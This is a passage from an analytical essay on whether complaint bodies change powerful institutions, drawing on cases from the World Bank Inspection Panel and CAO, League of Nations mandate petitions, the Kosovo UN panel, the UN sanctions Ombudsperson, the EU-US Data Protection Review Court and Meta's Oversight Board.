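An investigation does not guarantee a remedy. For most of the Panel's history, only managers reported on whether they had carried out their own action plans. Since 2016 they have had to send the board two such reports a year, but the Inspection Panel's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025) lists none between April 2024 and December 2025. Reforms in 2020 let the Panel check some plans itself. Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff* reports that experts thought the Bank's complaint bodies still had fewer powers than those of most development lenders. These records can be used to count investigations, but they are a poor guide to how many people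 received anything.

### Two projects that lost the Bank's money

When the Bank changes course after a complaint, the complaint is rarely the only pressure on it. Campaigners often write the complaint, brief journalists and lobby shareholder governments in the same month. It is easier to credit the complaint with the change if it revealed something the Bank did not know, or if the change corrects a fault that only the investigators had raised.

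The Panel's first case, in October 1994, concerned Arun III, a hydroelectric dam planned for a remote valley in Nepal at a cost of about $800 million. Managers insisted that they had followed every relevant policy, but the board allowed an investigation. The Panel found that the Bank had appraised and negotiated the project before completing the environmental assessment, and had not properly supervised the resettlement plans. James Wolfensohn, who became the Bank's president in 1995, ordered a separate review, which concluded that the dam was not economically viable. In August 1995 he withdrew the Bank's support.

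The Bank gave up a core decision here, but it is unclear how much the complaint contributed. The Bank's history gives two slightly different explanations for the review. According to one passage, Wolfensohn ordered it because he was new and wanted to strengthen the Bank's reputation. According to another, the Panel's questions about the economics led to it. The complainants had challenged the economics from the beginning, as had Nepali campaigners who wanted smaller power plants.

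A new president did not guarantee that a complaint would succeed. In 1996 people in Paraguay complained about the Yacyretá dam, which the Bank had helped to finance on the border with Argentina. Wolfensohn received Paraguayan fishermen in his office and told an executive to have documents translated for them within a week. But the board voted against an investigation and accepted last-minute action plans instead. One important difference is that Yacyretá was already generating electricity, while construction of Arun III had not begun. The Nepal complaint probably mattered because it gave a president with no stake in the project a documented reason to cancel it while cancelling was still cheap.

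The second case began in 1999 with a plan to resettle poor farmers in a traditionally Tibetan and Mongolian part of Qinghai, in western China. The International Campaign for Tibet, an American group, filed the complaint, and the Dalai Lama and the actor Richard Gere spoke out against the project. China objected that no local person had complained. The board avoided this objection by ordering an investigation itself, which it had never done before. The Panel found that the Bank had rated the project's environmental risk too low, and that people in the area were afraid to speak freely. Managers admitted several failings. In 2000 China gave up the Bank's money and said it would pay for the project itself.

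The campaign probably deserves most of the credit for that outcome. The United States and Germany had voted against the project before the Panel investigated, and the campaign had a film star's support, which few complaints have. But the Panel gave other shareholders a reason to object that had nothing to do with Tibet's political status. Its effect inside the Bank was clearer. Wolfensohn strengthened the environment department because he and others wanted to know how staff could have disagreed so widely about the project's risks. The protesters had not campaigned about risk categories, so this change can be credited to the investigation with more confidence.

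In both cases, local people may have gained less than the Bank gave up, because a project can continue after a lender withdraws. An Indian state-owned company later took over Arun III and began building a much larger dam there in 2018.

### Abuse on a Ugandan road

The complaint most likely to have changed a general rule came from villages along a road in western Uganda that the Bank was paying to upgrade. From 2014, residents reported that construction workers were sexually abusing girls, some of whom became pregnant. The Bank cancelled its funding for the road in December 2015, before the Panel had finished its investigation. In 2016 the Panel reported serious failures, and the Bank then set up a task force on gender-based violence in all its projects.

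According to HR Asia's *Task force recommends steps to tackle gender-based violence in World Bank-supported projects*, the task force called for clear guidance and for reporting procedures that would encourage staff to identify new cases. It also wanted the Bank's evaluators to review progress after four years. Since 2021 the Bank has been able to bar contractors from its projects for two years if they fail to meet their obligations to prevent sexual abuse. So residents of a few villages helped win the cancellation of a loan, new written policies and a penalty that could cost a construction company a lot of money.

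There is a strong case for crediting the complaint with the new rules. The Bank's own supervisors had apparently missed the abuse, so the residents told the Bank something it did not know. The rules addressed the specific danger the residents had described, of a large road project bringing hundreds of men with money into poor villages. The task force finished its work before the #MeToo movement spread in late 2017, so #MeToo cannot explain the policy. Ugandan and international organizations helped the residents and publicized the case, but their campaign depended largely on what the residents had reported. Bradlow and Hunter count the case among the system's successes.

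However, such a policy may not go against the Bank's preferences for long. Few managers want to defend a project on which workers abuse children. The complaint made the Bank act sooner and spend more than it otherwise would have, but the Bank did not have to stop building roads.

### The suspension of palm oil lending

In 2007 Indonesian and international organizations complained to the CAO about the IFC's support for Wilmar, one of the world's largest palm oil traders. They alleged that companies linked to Wilmar were clearing forest and taking land from indigenous communities. The CAO's audit, published in 2009, found that the IFC, which wanted to be in the palm oil business, had let commercial pressure override its own standards.

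The complainants were not satisfied with the IFC's first response and appealed to the World Bank Group's president, Robert Zoellick. In September 2009 he suspended new IFC investment in palm oil, then extended the suspension to the whole group. It lasted until 2011, when the group adopted a new strategy with stricter conditions.

Complaints about one company thus kept the World Bank Group out of an entire industry for about a year and a half, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of premise 4. The audit alone did not cause the suspension, since the IFC had already responded to it without stopping its lending. But campaigners had been criticizing palm oil for years, and the suspension came only after the CAO had confirmed that the IFC was breaking its own rules. Most likely, neither the complaint nor the campaign would have caused the suspension without the other. The suspension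 was temporary and did not return any land.

### Findings without remedy

In January 2023 the Panel registered a complaint about a road in the Bolivian department of Santa Cruz. It investigated and found that managers' failure to follow the Bank's policies had contributed to harm. The communities still report that they have received no redress, according to *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability* by the Bank Information Center, a Washington group that campaigns on the Bank. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) lists the case as one in which managers are carrying out their action plan. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a plan can be under way for years before anyone receives anything.

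People in Ecuador complained about a Bank-supported census project that the Bank Information Center blames for indigenous and Afro-Ecuadorian people losing social benefits. The Panel declined to investigate, which the center attributes to narrow eligibility rules. If the center is right, the complaint failed for much the same reason as the valley's objection to the dam.

The most troubling case for defenders of the Uganda reforms is Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in Africa in which the IFC had invested. The CAO opened an investigation in 2020 without waiting for a complaint and uncovered child sexual abuse at Bridge schools in Kenya. The Bank Information Center argues that the World Bank Group had not applied the lesson of Uganda. Timing is part of the explanation, because the IFC first invested in Bridge before the Ugandan case came to light. But the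 task force had dealt with World Bank-supported projects, and its recommendations did not automatically bind the IFC. The Ugandan complaint changed the World Bank's rules, but the IFC, which belongs to the same group, went on largely as before.

The IFC's managers were also accused of interfering with the investigation. ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) reports that the law firm Freshfields later found no intent to obstruct the CAO, but concluded that the IFC could have cooperated more promptly and rigorously.

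### From a rejected finding to the US Supreme Court

In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million to a Tata group company to build a 4,000-megawatt coal power plant at Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat, India. In 2011 people who fished nearby complained to the CAO that warm water from the plant was driving away fish and that salt had contaminated their groundwater. The CAO found in 2013 that the IFC had not properly assessed the risks to them. The IFC's managers rejected most of the findings, and the Bank's president accepted their response without requiring a remedy.

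The complaint had by then reached the end of the procedure, so in 2015 the villagers sued the IFC in Washington with help from EarthRights International. The IFC argued that American law gave it complete immunity, and two courts agreed. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one in *Jam v. IFC* that international organizations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which does not cover some commercial activities.

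The villagers still lost. A lower court decided in 2020 that the lawsuit was essentially about conduct in India rather than commercial activity in the United States, so the IFC remained immune. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a second appeal in 2022.

The case counts against premise 1, because the villagers took the IFC to court after going through the complaint procedure and could use the CAO's findings as evidence. It supports premise 4, because the plant kept running and the IFC paid them nothing. In *Waite and Kennedy*, European judges treated an internal appeals board as a reason to uphold immunity, whereas the American judges in this case were interpreting a 1945 statute, and the CAO's existence did not decide the matter.

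### How managers and directors resisted

The Panel's first chairman, Ernst-Günther Bröder, offered to resign when someone proposed turning the Panel's staff into the secretariat of a board committee. The proposal went no further. According to van Putten, after Bröder left, the Panel met growing resistance from managers defensive about criticism of their projects and from directors sensitive about investigations in their own countries. Sovacool, Naudé-Fourie and Tan-Mullins also treat management's resistance as one of the main limits on the Panel in *Disequilibrium in Development Finance* (2019).

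Besides open defiance, managers have resisted by disputing whether a policy applied, offering an action plan to head off an investigation, and accepting a finding but moving slowly on the remedy. Gonzalo Castro de la Mata, a former chair of the Inspection Panel, said in the Devex interview *World Bank Inspection Panel chair* that the Panel's effectiveness depended partly on the commitment of the Bank's leaders and board.

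The managers' resistance suggests that complaints do put pressure on the Bank, because managers would have little reason to dispute the Panel's jurisdiction if its findings didn't affect them. It also suggests that they often have enough power to escape that pressure, which critics can cite as evidence that the Panel is weak.

### Cambodia's microfinance borrowers

In June 2026 the IFC's board rejected a finding by the CAO outright. The case began in 2022, when 18 borrowers in Cambodia complained about lenders in which the IFC had invested. They said they had lost land and gone short of food because of pressure to repay. Some families told the CAO that their children had left school to help pay off debts. The IFC had put more than $400 million into microfinance in Cambodia. In its *Management Report* (2026), it said that it and its partners had recently helped about 400,000 small businesses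 and borrowers there get finance each year.

The CAO concluded that the IFC had broken its own sustainability policy. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026), IFC managers argued that the policy covered what borrowers did with a loan, while a separate set of client protection principles covered how they received and repaid it. The CAO disagreed, but the board sided with the managers and declared that the IFC had broken no policy.

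The board did approve a special plan for the 18 complainants. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026), the plan is meant to help them use existing complaint procedures in Cambodia. It also told the CAO to suspend its other microfinance cases, ten in Cambodia and one in Rwanda, and to accept no new ones. Janine Ferretti, the head of the CAO, resigned the day after the board announced its decision.

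This is the clearest example in the Bank's record of what critics predict. The board offered something to the individuals, protected a line of business it values, and closed the channel to everyone else with the same grievance. It also provides some of the evidence needed to support a claim about purpose, because the Bank reduced the channel's powers when the channel started to constrain it.

But the board still uses the ordinary procedure. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) reported that in July the board approved an action plan after the CAO's investigation of the Karot hydropower project in Pakistan. An action plan for one dam commits the IFC to much less than a ruling on how it must lend to microfinance companies worldwide. The World Bank Group once accepted a restriction on that scale, in the palm oil suspension, so the decision on Cambodia was not inevitable.

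### The merger of the complaint bodies

Two weeks before the Cambodia decision, the group's boards had voted to merge the Inspection Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO into one Independent Accountability Mechanism. The World Bank (2026) said the merger would make the process simpler and clearer for complainants. It promised that the new body would report to the boards and not to managers, and that the merger would follow a principle of "non-regression", meaning complainants should not have less protection than they have now.

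The Bank Information Center supports the merger because it thinks the existing system too often fails to provide a remedy. It points out that the Inter-American Development Bank's complaint body already covers both public and private projects, with fewer procedural hurdles. With a single body, the IFC might also have learned from the Uganda case. The center wants the new body to be able to open investigations itself and recommend remedies, neither of which the Panel can do.

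Opponents of merging the World Bank's three accountability bodies fear that a single body will be easier to control. Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel, a group that represents communities in such cases, said in *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms* that the existing bodies generally worked well and that integration was not strictly necessary. Bradlow and Hunter proposed two bodies, one for investigations and one for mediation. They wanted three people to lead the investigations, because a panel can withstand pressure from managers better than a single director.

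The way the boards reached the decision added to the distrust. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the Bank published the task force's final report only after the vote, so campaigners could not check beforehand what had changed since the draft. Dustin Schäfer, who wrote it, also argues that the Panel gave the Bank a credible claim to legitimacy, which governments have used to justify their contributions to the Bank when voters were sceptical. The boards listed protecting the group's reputation for accountability as one possible goal of a merger. Schäfer and other campaigners therefore use the Bank's need for legitimacy to bargain with it, warning that a weaker complaint body will no longer reassure its funders.

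Amoako and Megan Pearson make a similar argument in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026). They also describe people losing access to complaint channels for reasons unrelated to the merger. When the Bank and another lender finance a project together, some agreements now let people complain to only one of them. In early 2026, the board approved a dam in Bhutan on terms that denied the affected communities access to the CAO, although the IFC was helping to finance the dam.

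In November 2026 the boards named Um Woo-chong, a former executive of the Asian Development Bank, as head of the new body. He takes office on 18 January, according to *World Bank taps 2nd Korean vice president* (Choi, 2026). The policy that will govern the new body was still in development in October, and the three existing bodies are to continue under their own rules until the new body takes over. The IFC is also revising its sustainability policy, which will determine what people can complain about. If the IFC removes lending and debt collection from that policy, the new body could keep every power the CAO had and still be unable to consider complaints from Cambodia's borrowers.

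## Complaint bodies for foreigners under an outside authority

Cambodia's borrowers have some representation at the World Bank because their government is a member, though it has few votes. Other people have lived under outside authorities that gave them no representation. Over the past century, such authorities have governed foreigners' countries, frozen their bank accounts and collected their messages, and some have set up bodies to hear their complaints.

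French and Kirkham, in *Complaint and Grievance Mechanisms in International Law*, explain why an international organization might want a complaint mechanism. It gives people a realistic way to pursue a grievance that few courts will hear, and it gives the wider world tangible evidence that the organization is accountable. When they wrote, most mechanisms in the UN system dealt only with complaints from the UN's own staff.

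### Petitions to the League of Nations

After the First World War, the victors took over Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces. Countries such as Britain, France and New Zealand governed them under "mandates" from the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, rather than annexing them. Each governing power sent the League a yearly report, which the Permanent Mandates Commission reviewed in Geneva. The commission had about ten expert members, including several former colonial officials.

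The League's founding treaty did not mention petitions, but people sent them anyway. The Council adopted rules for handling them on 31 January 1923, according to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Eighteenth Session* (1930). People in a mandated territory had to submit a petition through the government they were complaining about, which forwarded it to Geneva with its own comments. People elsewhere could write to the Commission's chairman, who asked the governing power to respond if the petition seemed to deserve attention. The Commission then questioned an official from the governing power and sent its conclusions to the Council, where the largest colonial powers had permanent seats. The Commission did not hear petitioners or send investigators to the territory. It also refused petitions that were anonymous or violently worded, that a local court could decide, or that challenged the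 mandate itself.

An Arab petition from Palestine shows how the last of these rules worked. JTA's *What the Permanent Mandates Commission Recommended to the League Council* reports that the Commission separated the petition into two kinds of complaint. The first alleged abuses by administrators. The Commission heard the British High Commissioner's response to these claims, in which he disputed some facts and explained others, and it recommended no action. The second objected to the terms of the mandate, which the Council had approved in 1922 and the Commission had no power to change. The objection to the dam was removed from the valley's complaint in much the same way.

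The Commission wanted more power, and in 1926 it proposed a longer questionnaire for the governing powers and asked whether it could sometimes hear petitioners in person. *Mandate Problems*, a newspaper report from Geneva, describes how the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, strongly opposed both the "inquisitorial" questionnaires and a right for mandated peoples to petition the Commission. He worried that governments would lose authority in the territories. The Council refused to allow the hearings.

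The largest test came from Western Samoa, which New Zealand had governed under a mandate since 1920. By 1927 the Mau movement was refusing to cooperate with the administration, and New Zealand banished several Mau leaders, including the merchant Olaf Nelson. Nearly 8,000 Samoan men, the great majority of those on the islands, signed a petition for self-government. Nelson travelled to Geneva, but the Commission refused to hear him.

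One of the other petitioners, a former official named Newton Rowe, later reprinted the Commission's report in *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods*. The Commission had spent several sittings on Samoa and studied the findings of New Zealand's own royal commission. It sided with New Zealand and blamed Nelson for the unrest. Hassall's *New Zealand, the League of Nations, and the Mandate over Western Samoa* draws on the League's archives to argue that the Commission examined the case carefully. The Samoans still did not get what they had asked for. In December 1929 New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession and killed as many as eleven people.

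The historian Susan Pedersen, who examined the petitions in a 2012 article on Samoa and in her book *The Guardians* (2015), found that they seldom brought redress. But they did give petitioners a part in an international debate, since officials had to answer them on the record and newspapers and rival governments could read the answers. Petitioners learned to use the League's promises against the governing powers, and they found allies abroad. Pedersen argues that the League helped make the end of empire imaginable by obliging empires to keep justifying themselves in public.

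The Nation's *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face* draws a bleaker conclusion from the same book, that the League helped prolong colonialism. Both could be true, since League supervision may have made colonial rule respectable in the 1920s and also given later opponents a standard they could use against it. South Africa governed the former German colony of South-West Africa under a mandate and refused to leave. In 1970 the UN Security Council asked the International Court of Justice whether South Africa had any rights there, and the court advised the next year that its presence was illegal. The territory became independent as Namibia in 1990, when most of the people who had petitioned the League were long dead.

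Nobody outside could punish a governing power for ignoring a petition. The Council needed unanimity for most decisions, and petitioners had no court to turn to instead. The system mainly reassured people in Europe and America who had heard that the war was not about seizing colonies. The Samoans who signed the petition do not seem to have been reassured, since the Mau kept refusing to cooperate.

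### The Human Rights Advisory Panel in Kosovo

In June 1999, after NATO's war against Yugoslavia, the UN began governing Kosovo. Its mission there, known as UNMIK, ran the whole administration, including the police and the courts, and local judges could not try it. In 2004 the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, proposed a way to check whether the mission respected human rights. Two years later the head of the mission set up the Human Rights Advisory Panel.

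The president of the European Court of Human Rights nominated the three members of the Human Rights Advisory Panel, and the head of the UN mission appointed them. The panel took complaints from individuals and groups, asked the mission to respond, and decided whether the mission had violated their rights. It could then recommend an apology or compensation, but the head of the mission alone decided whether to act. According to the panel's *Annual report 2014*, no other body heard human rights complaints against a UN field mission.

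The panel registered 527 complaints. bne IntelliNews' *Human rights panel slams violations by UN mission in Kosovo* (2016) reports that many more people wanted to complain, but the mission had set a cutoff date of 31 March 2010. Most of the panel's decisions concerned complaints by relatives that the UN police had not properly investigated disappearances and killings around the end of the war. By the end of 2014, the panel had decided 168 of these cases and found a violation in 157. It found violations in 83 of its last 88 cases.

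The panel also avoided treating each complaint as an isolated case, which critics expect complaint channels to do. After reviewing more than 100 files on missing and murdered people, it concluded that the failures were systemic and that the mission's difficult start did not excuse them. In the file of a mother whose son had been abducted, it found a record of a November 2003 meeting at which officials had decided to keep open only those cases where they were likely to identify a suspect. They had closed her son's case under this policy, which affected many families.

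Yet the mission paid no compensation. In 2014 it published 99 responses to the panel's opinions, but the panel wrote that it followed almost none of the recommendations. UNMIK had an excuse for some of this, because it could no longer reopen investigations after Kosovo declared independence in 2008 and an EU mission took over much of the work on serious crimes. Jennifer Brush, the mission's former deputy head, made this argument to Prishtina Insight in *UN panel admits 'total failure' at holding Kosovo mission accountable*. But the UN could still have apologized and paid compensation without controlling the police.

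The UN mission in Kosovo housed Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian families in camps next to an old lead mine. Human Rights Watch's *UN Compensate Kosovo Lead Poisoning Victims* (2017) reports that about 600 people lived there. In 2016 the panel that heard complaints against the mission found that it had known of the health risks since November 2000 and had taken more than ten years to move the families somewhere safe. The panel recommended a public apology and individual compensation, but the mission declined to provide either. Prishtina Insight, citing the New York Times, later reported that Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had ordered a draft apology, and that his successor, António Guterres, dropped it on the advice of the UN's lawyers.

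Instead, Guterres expressed regret and announced a trust fund for community projects, to be financed by voluntary donations. Almost two years later, the fund had received nothing from member states, according to UN News' *UN must provide redress for minorities placed in toxic Kosovo camps* (2019). Eight years after the panel's finding, Civil Rights Defenders' *The situation of lead-poisoned Roma communities in Mitrovica, Kosovo, must be resolved* described the fund as still largely unfunded. Prishtina Insight attributes the UN's caution partly to fear of setting a precedent for other claims, including those over cholera in Haiti, where the UN relied on its immunity.

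The panel wrote in its final annual report, published in July 2016, that the process had "obtained no redress for the complainants" and that UNMIK had victimized them twice, the second time by encouraging them to put their hope in the panel. The panel apologized to them "for its role in this sham".

The head of the mission nevertheless welcomed the report and thanked the panel in UNMIK's *SRSG’s statement to the press*. For almost ten years, the UN could point to the panel when asked who held the mission to account. The panel was useful for that purpose because it was independent, but its independence also allowed it to publish hundreds of pages of evidence against the mission and then denounce the arrangement.

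Families had no better place to complain, because the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2007, in *Behrami and Saramati*, that it could not judge the acts of the UN mission. Dianne Post, the lawyer for the poisoned families, told Prishtina Insight that the member states' money was the only check on the UN's power. There is no sign that any government withheld money over the panel's findings.

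### How a Saudi businessman's lawsuit changed UN sanctions

The Security Council keeps a list of people and organizations that it links to Al-Qaida and, more recently, the Islamic State. Every country must freeze the assets of those listed and stop them from travelling. A committee with the same 15 members as the Council decides who goes on the list. In the early years, people on it often did not know the evidence against them, and they had to persuade a government to plead for them. Any one of the 15 members could block a removal.

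The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001. The EU then froze his assets, and he challenged the freeze in the EU's courts. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The judges had no power over the Security Council, but they ruled that the EU must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out the Council's orders.

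This threatened the sanctions, because if European courts kept cancelling asset freezes, people on the list could use banks in some of the world's main financial centres, and European governments would be in breach of their obligations to the UN. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal, but the committee could still ignore the result. The EU, meanwhile, had sent Kadi a short summary of the allegations and kept his money frozen. In September 2010 a lower EU court annulled the freeze again and remarked that the new Ombudsperson could not remove anyone without the committee's consent. Nine months later the Security Council gave the Ombudsperson's recommendations real force.

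A request now takes the following route:

1. The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments and other sources.
2. For about two more months, the Ombudsperson puts the case to the petitioner, usually in an interview, and hears the answers.
3. The Ombudsperson reports to the committee on whether there is still enough information to justify the listing, and recommends keeping or removing the name.
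4. If the recommendation is removal, the sanctions end after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep them, or a member refers the case to the full Security Council for a vote.

The fourth step reverses the old rule, under which a single government could keep a name on the list. A single government can now stop the committee from overriding the Ombudsperson. The committee did not override the Ombudsperson in the first five years.

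The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) had completed 102 cases, of which 71 ended in removal from the list and 31 in refusal. The removals covered 66 people and 28 organizations, a large number for a list that by then had only about 250 people on it. The work continues slowly. The office's *26th biannual report* lists four new petitions over about six months. A Bahamas Customs notice, *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, records that the committee removed another name after a review in June 2025. Kadi came off the list through the Ombudsperson in October 2012.

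These are among the best results of any complaint channel, but they have limits. The Ombudsperson asks whether the listing is justified today, not whether it was originally a mistake, and people removed from the list receive no compensation for the years they had no access to their money. Petitioners may never see the confidential evidence. In 2021 the Swiss judge who held the post, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned and complained that the UN had not given the office enough independence. The Security Council has also kept the sanctions regime itself, which is surely the decision it values most.

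The new office also did not satisfy the European Court of Justice, which had helped bring it about. In July 2013 the court upheld Kadi's second victory and held that the UN's procedure still did not give people effective judicial protection. The Ombudsperson may have reassured some European governments, but judges continued to demand to see the evidence themselves.

### A court for Europeans who suspect American surveillance

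American intelligence agencies face fewer restrictions when collecting foreigners' communications than when collecting Americans'. A German who suspects them of reading her email cannot vote for the Congress that permits it, and would struggle to sue in an American court because she usually cannot prove that they collected anything.

The EU has some power over this because its law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. American technology companies need that data to serve European customers. In 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, the European Court of Justice struck down the first agreement that allowed the transfers. A second agreement, Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle complaints about surveillance.

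In July 2020 the court struck that agreement down too, in the judgment known as *Schrems II*. It ruled that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary. It also found that the ombudsperson was not a substitute for a court, because she belonged to the State Department and nothing showed that she could give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

In October 2022 President Biden answered both objections with an executive order. It required the agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate for a list of purposes, and led to the creation of the Data Protection Review Court. The European Commission approved a third agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

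The German would now complain to her own data protection authority and would not have to prove that anyone had read her email. Her complaint goes to an official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who investigates and can order the agencies to correct a violation, for example by deleting data. If she is dissatisfied, she can take the case to the review court. Three judges from outside the government then examine the secret record, and a lawyer with a security clearance argues for her interests. The lawyer can send her questions but cannot tell her what the file contains. The court's decision binds the agencies.

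At the end she receives a standard reply saying that the review either found no violation or led to an order to fix one. It doesn't say which, and it neither confirms nor denies that she was under surveillance. She may learn more years later if the agencies declassify the file. Because all complainants get the same letter whatever the outcome, outsiders cannot work out from it how often complaints succeed. Research on the voice effect gives little reason to expect that such a letter would make people feel heard.

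The procedure may matter more to the companies that move data and to the European officials who approved the agreement. In *Latombe*, the first direct challenge to the agreement, the French MP Philippe Latombe argued that the review court was not independent and that the agencies collected data in bulk without adequate safeguards. Hogan Lovells' *Transatlantic data transfers* explains that it was uncertain whether he could bring the case, because an individual who challenges an EU act has to show that it concerns him individually.

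The EU's General Court rejected his arguments on 3 September 2025. It found the review court independent, partly because the US attorney general can dismiss its judges only for cause, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains that the General Court did not require a judge to approve bulk collection beforehand. It was enough that a court could review the collection afterwards, and the General Court accepted that the review court could do this.

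Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge*. He has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the agreement's approval or, failing that, to send the case back to the General Court. The Court of Justice had not ruled by December 2025, when WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) noted that this court had historically been more sceptical of American surveillance than the General Court.

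By then, one of the safeguards the General Court relied on had weakened. The attorney general appoints the review court's judges in consultation with the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American agency that also reviews how the complaint procedure works. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member and no quorum. The General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, so it did not have to decide whether this mattered. The review court remained in place, but the executive order and regulation that protect its judges from dismissal can be rewritten by a president and an attorney general without asking Congress.

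### What an outside court could withhold

The stronger procedures did come where an outside court could deny the authority something it wanted.

| Channel | Who has the last word | Known results | What an outside court could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| League petitions | The League's Council, which included the main colonial powers | Publicity, seldom redress | Nothing |
| Kosovo panel | The head of the UN mission | Violations in nearly all the missing-persons cases, no compensation | Nothing |
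| Sanctions Ombudsperson | The Ombudsperson, unless the committee unanimously disagrees or the Security Council votes to keep the name | 71 of 102 requests granted | Europe's enforcement of the sanctions |
| Data Protection Review Court | The review court | Hidden from complainants | European data for American companies |

The timing supports this explanation. The Security Council strengthened the Ombudsperson within a year after an EU court pointed out the office's weakness. In the American case, the reform matched the judgment even more closely. The European judges in *Schrems II* faulted the old ombudsperson for lacking independence and binding powers, and the new court received some of both. Complainants still don't learn the result, which the judges had not insisted on.

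Biden's order opens the American procedure only to people from countries that the attorney general has designated. To qualify, a country must allow, or be expected to allow, commercial transfers of personal data to the United States. The first designations covered the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, followed by Britain and Switzerland. People in countries without such a data arrangement cannot use the procedure, even if the same agencies are watching them.

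The Security Council was already moving toward fairer sanctions procedures before Kadi won in 2008. World leaders had called for them in 2005, and in 2006 the UN opened an office that passed on requests for removal from the sanctions list. A group of mostly European governments had also been lobbying for an independent reviewer. The judgments probably led the Council to act sooner and concede more.

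Legal pressure has not had the same effect on the UN's other sanctions lists either. EU courts can also review asset freezes against people on those lists, but the Ombudsperson deals only with the list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State. People on most of the other lists still depend on an office that reports its findings but leaves the decision to the committee. Because European judges could threaten enforcement of all the lists, that threat alone cannot explain why only one got an Ombudsperson.

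The Security Council also loses little by taking one man off a sanctions list once the evidence against him is out of date, whereas compensating families in Kosovo could have exposed the UN to claims from every country where it sends peacekeepers. A court with power over the UN might have made the Kosovo panel more effective, but it would have met much stronger resistance than the judges in *Kadi* did.

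Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, and the two successful ones both involve the courts of the European Union, which controls access to one of the world's largest markets. The Security Council and the White House would have had little reason to respond to the same judgments from a court in a small, poor country. Kadi was not a European citizen, but he had money in Europe that a European court could unfreeze. His case then helped people with no money in Europe, because anyone on the list can petition the Ombudsperson, regardless of their nationality or where they keep their money.

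## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to let outsiders review what it allows people to post, though no court had ordered it to do so. In 2018 the company faced public anger over hate speech in Myanmar, Russian influence operations and the misuse of personal data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested something like a Supreme Court for Facebook a little over a week before he testified to Congress. The board chose its first cases in October 2020. It is the fullest test so far of a complaint channel created by a private company for people all over the world, most of whom cannot vote in the country whose laws govern the company.

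The founding documents of Meta's Oversight Board are unusual in discussing legitimacy openly. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) quotes memos by Noah Feldman, the law professor who proposed the idea to the company. Feldman argued that a public body modelled on a court would "capture the legitimacy benefits of decisional independence". Claims about a complaint channel's purpose require this kind of evidence. But Feldman also wanted the Board to push back against censorship, so legitimation was not the only aim.

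### How the Board works

A user whose post Meta has removed must first appeal to Meta. If that fails, the user can appeal to the Board. Since 2021, people have also been able to appeal when Meta leaves up a post they think it should remove. The Board picks a few cases, questions Meta, invites public comments, and judges each of Meta's decisions against the company's own rules and international human rights law.

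| What the Board can do | What Meta has promised in return |
|---|---|
| Rule that a post must go back up or come down | Obey, and treat identical posts in the same context alike |
| Recommend changes to rules or systems | Reply publicly within 60 days |
| Advise on a wider policy question, if Meta asks | Reply publicly within 60 days |
| Ask Meta for information | Answer, unless Meta decides the Board does not reasonably need it |

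The charter calls rulings on posts binding but provides no way to enforce them. Meta has obeyed them anyway, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years.

Meta pays for the Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million at the start, $150 million more in 2022 and $30 million in 2024. Meta cannot take this money back if it dislikes a ruling, and only the trustees can remove a member. This makes the Board more independent than the company complaint procedures that Machura doubted could absorb protest. But Meta kept most of its business outside the Board's authority. When Douek wrote, the Board could not review decisions about accounts, advertising, groups or which posts Meta promotes.

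### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals in 2024, two thirds of them from outside the United States and Canada. The Board issued 65 decisions that year, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Only 3 percent of appeals came from Sub-Saharan Africa, and 7 percent came from Central and South Asia, which includes India.

The Board cites the number of appeals it receives as a sign of demand, but Douek points out that this number is tiny compared with the number of decisions Meta makes. In late 2022, Meta acted on about 35.6 million pieces of content a day, roughly 10,000 for every appeal that reached the Board. Only about 2.5 percent of the people who appealed to Meta went on to appeal to the Board.

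Nearly half of the 65 decisions were summary decisions. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that these deal with posts on which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected the case. The Board still announces that it has "overturned" Meta. In 2022 Meta conceded it had been wrong in 32 of the 50 cases the Board shortlisted. Without the Board those mistakes would probably have stood, so the users gained something. But Meta gave up nothing it wanted, so most of these rulings corrected the company without restraining it.

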